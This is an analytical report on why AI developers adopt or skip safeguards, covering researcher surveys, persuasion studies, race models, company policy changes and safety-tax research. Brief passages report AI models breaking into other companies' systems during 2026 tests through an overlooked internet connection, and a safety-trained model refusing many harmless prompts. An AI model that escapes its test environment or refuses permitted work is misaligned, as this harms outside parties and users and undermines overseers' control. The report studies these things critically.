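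People who were more familiar with the term were slightly more concerned. Familiarity had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. It had almost no correlation (0.09) with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which 77 per cent of the sample held. These figures only weakly support Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample also included ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that supported Field's study, who could account for much of the first correlation by themselves.

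In a much larger survey, few AI researchers named catastrophe as their main worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. Asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI, 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control, meaning the problem of making AI do what people want. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes the result as a corrective to media hype and adds that the 3 per cent figure was much the same in universities and in industry.

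But asking people for their greatest worry doesn't show which other dangers they recognise. A researcher may think that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of wiping out humanity and still worry more about jobs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) recounts a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was one in twenty. The two results are compatible, although O'Donovan and colleagues distrust the 2023 survey, partly because it treated researchers as forecasters and came from an organisation that focuses on existential risk.

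Specialists in AI risk also differ over which risks concern them most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of risk that concerned them most from a list of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8 per cent of them. Random picking would have given each risk about 12.5 per cent.

The UCL answers are also more than two years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of them may have been thinking of unemployment rather than catastrophe, and the questions differ too much from UCL's to measure a trend. Still, this result makes it less likely that most researchers see nothing to worry about.

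None of these surveys focused on the people who approve releases. In the UCL sample, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. At frontier companies, general ignorance of the danger is now hard to find. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of these companies warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. These companies are sometimes unaware of a particular fact, such as that a test machine has a working internet connection. A developer that has never considered catastrophe is more likely to be a university group, a small firm or an open-source project, but neither Field nor the UCL team reported separate results for small firms or open-source projects.

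### Whether information changes anyone

Field also ran an experiment in which each participant rated nine statements about AI risk, read a short text, and then rated the statements again. The software chose the text at random from four: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI might escape control; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*; part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future; and a baseline WIRED article that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. Readers found the Russell excerpt the most convincing. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant.

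The researcher Vael Gates had a more encouraging result from long conversations. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, almost all of whom had submitted papers to leading conferences. One argument Gates put to them was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 called the argument valid, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment, the field that studies the problem. Five to six months later, Gates emailed most of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new in their work.

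The two results conflict less than they seem to. A conversation can address each person's objections, while Field's participants spent less than five minutes reading a text that might not have addressed theirs. They had also just written down their opinions, and people don't like to contradict themselves within minutes. Only 87 of them continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if evenly spread, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

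Gates's method, on the other hand, probably exaggerates the effect. There was no control group, so some interviewees may have changed their minds because of something else that happened in those months. Others may have wanted to be kind to an interviewer they liked. A "lasting effect" also doesn't have to mean more concern. Of the people who had called the alignment argument valid, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect and 19 per cent reported new action at work, compared with 60 and 9 per cent of everyone else. The 15 per cent who reported new action at work (12 people) are therefore a better guide to whether developers will adopt safeguards than the 51 per cent who reported a lasting effect, though even 15 per cent is probably too high.

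Kestin and Soares offer a clue about who is most likely to change their minds. In March 2026 Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, gave a short talk at Harvard and then discussed objections with Kestin, a physicist there. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the subject.

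| Familiarity before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers moved most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. However, this study had no control group either, the second survey came straight after the event, and Soares was both the speaker and an author. The audience had also chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate was already about 50 per cent before anyone spoke, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. An event that increases concern among people who are already worried may have no effect on a developer who sees no danger.

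### The danger and the safeguard

Field's experiment and the Harvard survey mainly measured whether people came to see AI as more dangerous. But d in the safeguard inequality is how much the developer believes a particular safeguard would reduce the probability of catastrophe, and d can stay at zero no matter how frightened the developer becomes.

Suppose a talk raises a firm's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent. If the firm thinks better testing would remove a twentieth of the danger, it now expects testing to lower that probability by 1 percentage point, which is enough to justify a large expense. If it thinks nothing it does will change the outcome, it expects no reduction and won't spend anything. It might even speed up to make profits while it can.

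A briefing should describe both the danger and a safeguard, with evidence that the safeguard works. In the 2026 cybersecurity tests, an email telling Anthropic that the test machines could reach the internet, and how to check, might have prevented the break-ins. Another essay on extinction would not have helped, since Anthropic had already published many of its own.

### Argument, demonstrations, incidents and training

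Argument works best on people who have the time and inclination to argue, so academics are the natural audience. Field notes in a review of earlier work that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by their peers to philosophy. A conversation like Gates's takes too long to hold with thousands of people, but it may be worthwhile with a professor who runs a large laboratory or the lead maintainer of a popular open-source project, because either can change what many others do.

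For a small firm, a demonstration on its own model is usually better. The firm doesn't have to accept a theory about future AI to see that its product will explain how to make a virus more contagious. Demonstrations also answer a common objection. Some of Gates's interviewees wanted to see examples in current systems before they would consider working on alignment, and one of Field's respondents dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others told Gates that testing would catch any problem before release. The 2026 break-ins count against that view, because the models broke into other companies' systems during testing.

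A developer who sees one alarming result can fix that one case and assume the problem is solved. If the demonstration used someone else's model, the developer can reply that their own is different. And if the demonstration fails, the developer may conclude that the model is safe, even if the tester lacked the skill to bring out the dangerous behaviour.

Incident reports can move people who were already convinced by argument. Altman had signed the statement on extinction in 2023, yet according to Axios he called the Hugging Face breach the first he had experienced "viscerally". He later said that AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly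 at full speed for much longer. But the breach also brought OpenAI bad publicity, so the company may have paused some work as much because of its own losses as because it saw the danger differently.

Other developers can use an incident report even if it doesn't shock them, because they can learn from it where to look for similar problems. Anthropic overlooked its own accident for seven months, and a developer in that position benefits from a precise account of another developer's accident. Such accounts need to be prompt and detailed, and to reach small companies as well as large ones. Irregular warned the developers it had worked with, but a start-up that ran similar tests with a different contractor would have learned of Google's case only from the press, several weeks later.

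Professional training is slower, and the evidence for it is indirect. Field took the machine-learning terms in the survey from Stanford courses, and every respondent had at least some knowledge of machine-learning algorithms, but a third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. Researchers evidently learn what their courses cover, so a course that included tests for dangerous capabilities would probably teach them to run such tests. Many would be willing to learn, since two-thirds of the UCL sample agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the world. None of these studies followed anyone from the classroom to a release, so they do not show whether graduates would release models more carefully. Training is best suited to universities and the small firms that hire their students, and it is too slow to help with a model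 due for release within a month.

### Safe defaults

A default safeguard can protect people even if a developer never thinks about the danger. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of more than 45 AI researchers and practitioners in San Francisco. They observe that most companies offering closed models over the internet build in some protection, such as filters that screen users' requests and the model's replies. Developers who use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, often have to find and install their own. The available tools duplicate one another and often don't work together, which adds time and cost.

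Suppose instead that the most popular software for running open-weight models came with a good filter already switched on. The careless firm in the earlier example valued its safeguard at only $0.1 billion because it saw hardly any danger. Even without a briefing, it would keep a built-in safeguard that cost it $0.05 billion in lost performance. A firm that saw no danger at all would gain by switching the filter off, but many small teams would never do so, because someone would have to notice the filter, decide it was a nuisance and remove it.

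Defaults are useful in testing too. If testing software blocked every outside connection until two people deliberately opened it, a single oversight like the one behind the 2026 break-ins would be less likely to let a model out. This safeguard would apply even if the testers did not believe their model might attack a real company.

François and colleagues recommend lowering the barriers to safety tools but do not measure how much harm this would prevent. Several of them work for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, so they have an interest in a remedy that keeps models open. Open-source developers may also be most likely to accept this remedy. Most researchers in the UCL survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and people who see release as a public service are more likely to add a filter than to withhold a model.

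A filter doesn't stop a model from misbehaving during training, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Defaults can also become outdated as people find new uses for AI. Frontier developers write much of their own software, so defaults in common tools mostly protect against mistakes by smaller developers.

### Developers who stay unmoved

Field's respondents tended either to see AI as a controllable tool or to see advanced AI as an agent that might slip out of control. Those who saw it as a tool were more likely to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly, and that others overstated catastrophic risk. A warning about AI that protects itself sounds absurd to people with this view, and more facts about the technology are unlikely to persuade them.

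These beliefs were also correlated with what people wanted. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents who wanted AI that outperforms the best human scientists "soon" gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn it off, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it. Field's data can't show whether the belief led to the wish or the reverse. If the wish came first, a person who heard a better argument about off switches would probably just look for another reason to continue.

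Further argument is usually a waste of time with an entrenched developer, which keeps changing its objections but never its conclusion, and with an informed sceptic, who may give the same careful answer every time. It is more promising to justify the same safeguard with a reason they already accept. Someone who regards AI as a tool will still agree that tools malfunction, that customers dislike security breaches and that an engineer ought to know what a test system can connect to. Such a person might seal off the test environment without changing their beliefs about extinction. This approach fails when a safeguard makes sense only to someone who expects a catastrophe, such as delaying a profitable model by six months.

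### Warnings that attract competitors

A warning that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity is also an advertisement for AI, because anyone who believes the warning learns that the technology might soon surpass every other invention and that someone will own it.

OpenAI is the best-documented example of a company founded partly out of fear of who else might develop AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men and several others launched OpenAI that December, and the email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic with safety as its declared purpose. Both companies were meant to be more careful than their rivals,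 but they also added competitors to the race.

In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for decades, had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

The tweet is weak evidence, since Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic. The email is stronger, because he wrote it in private before the company existed. It shows that he took the danger seriously and decided to build the technology himself, but not that the race would have been slower without the warnings. Google already owned DeepMind by then, and a technology with such obvious commercial value would have attracted other companies eventually.

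The UCL survey shows a hint of the same pattern. Researchers who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The researchers who gave these two answers were not necessarily the same people, but a speaker who convinces an audience that human-level AI is coming may increase both the number who worry about these risks and the number who want AI developed quickly.

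A public warning can make developers more careful and still raise the risk of a harmful release if it also attracts new competitors. In the earlier example, five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful release for a safe one, so the chance that at least one of them releases is 41 per cent. If a warning lowers every company's chance of a mistake to 8 per cent but attracts one new company, the overall chance falls slightly, to 1 − 0.92⁶, or 39 per cent. If it attracts two, the overall chance rises to 44 per cent.

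It is safer to brief developers that are already building a dangerous system than those that are not, because the briefing might excite the latter into building one. The briefing should focus on how the system fails and how to prevent it, and include no more than necessary about what the system could achieve. It is a bad sign if the audience asks mainly how much computing power the system needs and how far ahead the leaders are. It is a worse sign if a listener comes back a few months later with investors and a plan to build the system responsibly.

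### From careless to reckless

Even a perfect briefing changes only d. Suppose the firm from the earlier example, which would bear a tenth of the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe, is considering three safeguards. Each would cut the probability of catastrophe by a further percentage point, but the firm believes the reduction would be only 0.01 percentage points. Recording everything its AI agents do would cost $0.05 billion, outside testing would cost $2 billion, and delaying its next model would cost $15 billion.

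Before the briefing, the firm values each safeguard at $0.1 billion and adopts only the recording. Afterwards it values each at $10 billion and adds the testing, which is worth $100 billion to the world, so the briefing does a lot of good. But the firm still turns down the delay, even though it now fully understands what the delay would prevent.

The briefing has made the firm safer, but it has also made the firm reckless about the delay. This does not justify withholding the information, since the risk has fallen and the delay is no less likely than before. However, the firm now has a motive to avoid the next briefing, or to keep the record of this one short, because what it knows can be held against it.

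When a firm promptly adopts the cheap safeguards and thanks those who raised the issue, but says nothing about the expensive one, explaining the danger again will not help. *Pacing the Frontier* comes from employees who understand the danger as well as anyone, and it describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone.

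## Why developers who see the danger go ahead

Delay would have cost the firm that turned it down $15 billion. About $5 billion of that is the direct cost of salaries, idle computers and delayed sales. The other $10 billion is the market position the firm expects to lose if its rivals launch while it waits, because some customers will sign with them and never come back. A firm with no rivals would delay, because it would pay only the $5 billion, which is less than the $10 billion the safeguard is worth to it.

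Even if its rival delays, a firm may do no better by delaying than by launching at once. Suppose two such firms would each lose everything in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. Each firm's delay cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth $10 billion to each firm. If only one firm delays, the other takes $10 billion of business from it. The table shows what the first firm gains or loses compared with both launching at once.

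| | Rival delays | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Firm delays | +$15 billion | −$5 billion |
| Firm launches | +$20 billion | 0 |

The firm is $5 billion better off launching, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both launch, although each would be $15 billion better off if both delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from the rival to delay doesn't solve it, because the firm does best by launching while the rival keeps its word.

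### How a race lowers safety

The two firms could only delay or launch. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

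Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values another team's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ, which sets how much skill matters. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

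A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. The race settles where these two effects balance and no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses

safety = μ / (enmity × number of teams)

up to the maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, and the extra risk a team takes matters only if it wins. With ten teams, a team that cuts a corner expects to face the consequences only one time in ten.

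The next table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous in this example. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid. When everyone's capability is public, a strong team also takes risks if another is close behind. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. It settles on a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At any higher level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake by cutting its own precautions. At 0.3, the runner-up would have to abandon safety altogether to overtake, and certain disaster is no better for it than losing.

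This information is about who is ahead, not how dangerous AI is. AI companies publish test scores when they release a model, so each has a fair idea of where the others stand. Keeping progress secret might calm the race, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it also makes trust and agreements harder to build. They prefer to reduce enmity, for example through joint projects, and to encourage teams to merge. With two teams and μ at 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's.

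Adding teams can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. When skill matters a great deal, this effect outweighs the danger that extra teams add. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

The percentages are useless as forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or μ for real companies. The model also has a single finishing line, whereas real developers release one model after another and can learn from the failures of each. The model's reason for cutting corners still applies to real developers, and it doesn't depend on their misjudging the danger, since every team in the model knows exactly how much risk it is taking.

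### When a bigger catastrophe does not slow the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers would not hold back, however large the possible catastrophe, if it would hurt every competitor equally.

Suppose two developers are competing for an AI worth $1 trillion to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs $0.1 trillion and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each developer $10 trillion. The one that goes first has a 90 per cent chance of gaining the $1 trillion, so it expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 − 0.1, a loss of $0.2 trillion. The one that waits gains nothing and still has a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 trillion, so it expects to lose $1 trillion. Both expect to lose money, but the one that goes first expects to lose $0.8 trillion less.

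If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, going first would mean an expected loss of $9.2 trillion and waiting would mean one of $10 trillion. The difference is still $0.8 trillion, because the expected cost of catastrophe is the same either way. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it. This range runs from about $0.11 trillion to $1.22 trillion in the first case and extends to $11.2 trillion in the second, so a worse catastrophe widens it.

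The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that a developer's rival will deploy anyway, at the same level of risk. If both waited, each would lose nothing instead of $0.2 trillion. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint can be stable when the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while the new one describes a race already under way. The main question is therefore whether each developer is right to believe that its rival can't be stopped.

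Tan also expects that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because they don't reduce the reward for winning. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face breach is slight evidence against this, but one company pausing doesn't show that the race as a whole slowed.

### An AI race with 338 players

These models assume that people calculate carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people actually behave in a race. They paired volunteers online and told them to imagine that they ran competing technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 players.

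In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

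Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Players at the higher risk levels therefore had a strong shared interest in playing Safe. They still chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels, compared with 64 per cent in the low-risk group.

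Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. That group chose Unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk.

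They then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time after a rival's Unsafe move. Players were less likely to choose Unsafe when ahead, with a coefficient of −0.296 for each step of the lead.

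Both findings are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of being ahead applied only when both players had just chosen Safe. It was barely significant, and in one version of the analysis it was not significant. When a separate analysis allowed for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout, the effect of the rival's move fell from 0.607 to 0.282 and just missed significance. Some of what looks like a reaction to the rival may therefore be a difference between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against reading the coefficients as cause and effect.

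The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. That could make real developers more willing to take risks than the players were, because they would bear a smaller share of the loss, or less willing, because someone who gambles with £2 may hesitate to gamble with other people's lives. The experiment does show that many people chose speed despite a large risk to themselves, but because every group faced the same competition, it can't show that less competition would have made anyone safer.

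### What the companies promised and what they changed

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies then went on building more powerful models. Two of the companies have since written that their own precautions may depend on what their rivals do.

In April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under this version, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. But a company that only has to be safer than its least careful rival can lower its standards whenever that rival does.

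In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found that the policy allowed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisers. A board committee was supposed to oversee such decisions, but Altman helped to lead that committee at the time. They analysed what the policy permits, so their findings don't establish that Altman ever used this power.

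Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment was in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

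The company's main reason is the problem in the first table. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

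Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the protections that more capable models would need might be impossible for one company to build. For example, the highest security standard in a report by the research organisation RAND, designed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

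The last reason differs from the others because a company can't be blamed for failing to do the impossible. But it could still decline to build a model it can't protect, which is roughly what the old commitment required. That option is unattractive because a competitor might build the model instead.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain without competitors doing the same. It reported that its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse had been feasible at a reasonable cost, and it promised to maintain or improve them. It also said it would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would do the same if it had not yet matched its competitors' safeguards and had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could show that the risk was contained. In both situations Anthropic would lose less of its market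 position by delaying, either because nobody is close behind or because the others are bearing similar burdens. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but competitors and customers can't rely on that as they could on a commitment.

The change can also affect other companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them again. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. If rivals come to share that view, Anthropic will find it harder to reach the sort of agreement it says it wants.

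Waiting is expensive even without competition, because developers have to pay for data centres and satisfy investors. A news report carried by ArcaMax describes how the founders' early ideals conflicted with the need to make money, and notes that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024 and later became a more conventional for-profit company. This pressure is part of the direct cost of a delay. If every company had to wait, none would lose customers to a rival, but each would still have bills to pay and no new product to sell.

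On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, whose Harvard talk was mentioned earlier. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the technologist known as Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

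Such a mixed group is unlikely to share a single motive, and some signers run or helped found other AI companies. The charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is hard to sustain, because the company announced the February change and published its reasons. The charge of racing is much harder to dismiss. In September, Fortune (2026) reported a similar complaint from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. The statement calls Anthropic's conduct "reckless". Anthropic had already answered in its February policy that a careful company that stops may leave more careless developers in control.

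### The case for staying in front

Whether a developer is reckless to go ahead despite knowing the danger depends on its justification. The usual one is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to do it. A careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models, show others that safeguards are practical, and use its own AI to fix security holes before a more dangerous system exploits them. If it drops out, it loses these opportunities and others keep building.

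Anthropic can point to some influence of this kind. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023, and that governments drew on such policies when writing laws that require safety frameworks. Nobody knows whether the others would have done the same without Anthropic, which has since loosened the policy they copied.

Whether the argument works depends on how much safer the careful company is, how likely it is to win, and how much its presence speeds up everyone else. Suppose a less careful company with no close competitor would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company enters, and both speed up. The chance is now 7 per cent if the careful company wins and 15 per cent if the other does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk rises to 11 per cent, and the careful company has done harm by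 competing. If the careful company has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 8.6 per cent. These figures are invented, but anyone who uses the argument is relying on similar estimates.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the assumption that rivals will race no matter what one does. They write mainly about countries racing to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. They represent their opponents' view by giving each side a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

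But one side's choice can influence the other's. If holding back gave an 80 per cent chance that the other side would too, and the other side would certainly race if the first did, then holding back would be worth 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 on average, and racing 2. The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else. If they are right, coming second would be less frightening.

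Their objection applies more strongly to two governments than to one company among several. Two governments can negotiate with and monitor each other. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI might follow, but Google, xAI or any of the Chinese developers could still keep the race going. A company therefore has better grounds than a government for treating the race as a given, but no better grounds for refusing to help end it.

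Tan identifies a different weakness, which is that the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the calculation when a developer believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. In the earlier example, a catastrophe would cost each side $10 trillion. If the developer puts its own chance of causing one at 10 per cent and its rival's at 20 per cent, going first appears to save it another $1 trillion. This apparent saving grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear AI most can have the strongest reason to race. Tan finds versions of this belief in the public positions of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. At most one of them can be right that his own company is the safest, though each may sincerely believe it.

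Even if a company has good reason to stay ahead, that reason justifies skipping only the safeguards that would make it lose its lead. Before the 2026 cybersecurity tests, Anthropic could have checked the internet connection in very little time and without giving OpenAI any advantage. Competition with OpenAI therefore doesn't excuse skipping the check, though it might excuse refusing to delay a model by six months.

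The test for a delay is whether waiting would have made the world safer overall. The delay in the running example lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Suppose it also makes a less careful rival more likely to take the lead, which would raise the probability of catastrophe by 6 points. If the delay increases the rival's chance of leading by 10 percentage points, this adds 0.6 points of risk, less than the 1 point the delay removes. The delay is still worthwhile, and a firm that knows this and launches anyway is reckless. If the delay increases the rival's chance by 30 percentage points, the added risk is 1.8 points and the firm is right to launch. Launching can therefore be reckless for one firm and not for another, even if both have the same knowledge of the danger.

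No public evidence settles which side of this line Anthropic or OpenAI is on. The companies are poor judges because they profit from one of the answers. An outsider can ask a company to publish its estimate of what a delay would do, and can compare its safeguards with those of the rival it says would take its place. A company that opposes a workable common rule merely to protect its profits can no longer use competition as its justification.

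## Making safety cheaper

A developer that rejects a safeguard because of its rivals may still accept one with a lower safety tax. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the money, time and performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Lowering it appeals to funders and governments because nobody has to negotiate an agreement first, and the developer can still care mainly about its own profits.

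### What the tax consists of

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on one approach to alignment, distinguishes how hard a safety method is to carry out, including the computing power and data it needs, from how well the finished model performs. A method that is easy to apply can still produce a model that performs badly.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affected an open model that reasons step by step before it answers. They trained it on 1,000 examples to refuse harmful requests, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors and so cost almost nothing. When the examples were short, blunt refusals, the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer fell from 60 per cent to under 1 per cent, but the model's average score in maths and science fell from 63 to 32 per cent. When the examples included reasoning before the refusal,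 the average score fell by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 31 per cent of the time.

Better methods can avoid most of this loss. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) describes a method that trains a model for safety and reasoning together, in many small steps. When a safety step would make reasoning worse, the method removes the conflicting part and keeps the rest. On tests of maths, coding and general knowledge, a model with 7 billion parameters went from 65.5 to 64.8, and one with 14 billion went from 73.4 to 73.8.

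However, the smaller model's score appears to belong to a version that refused 48 per cent of harmless prompts in tests full of suspicious-looking questions, compared with 5 per cent for the original model. Extra training on harmless prompts reduced the version's refusal rate to 22 per cent. The model therefore loses less of its reasoning ability, but annoys more customers by refusing harmless requests.

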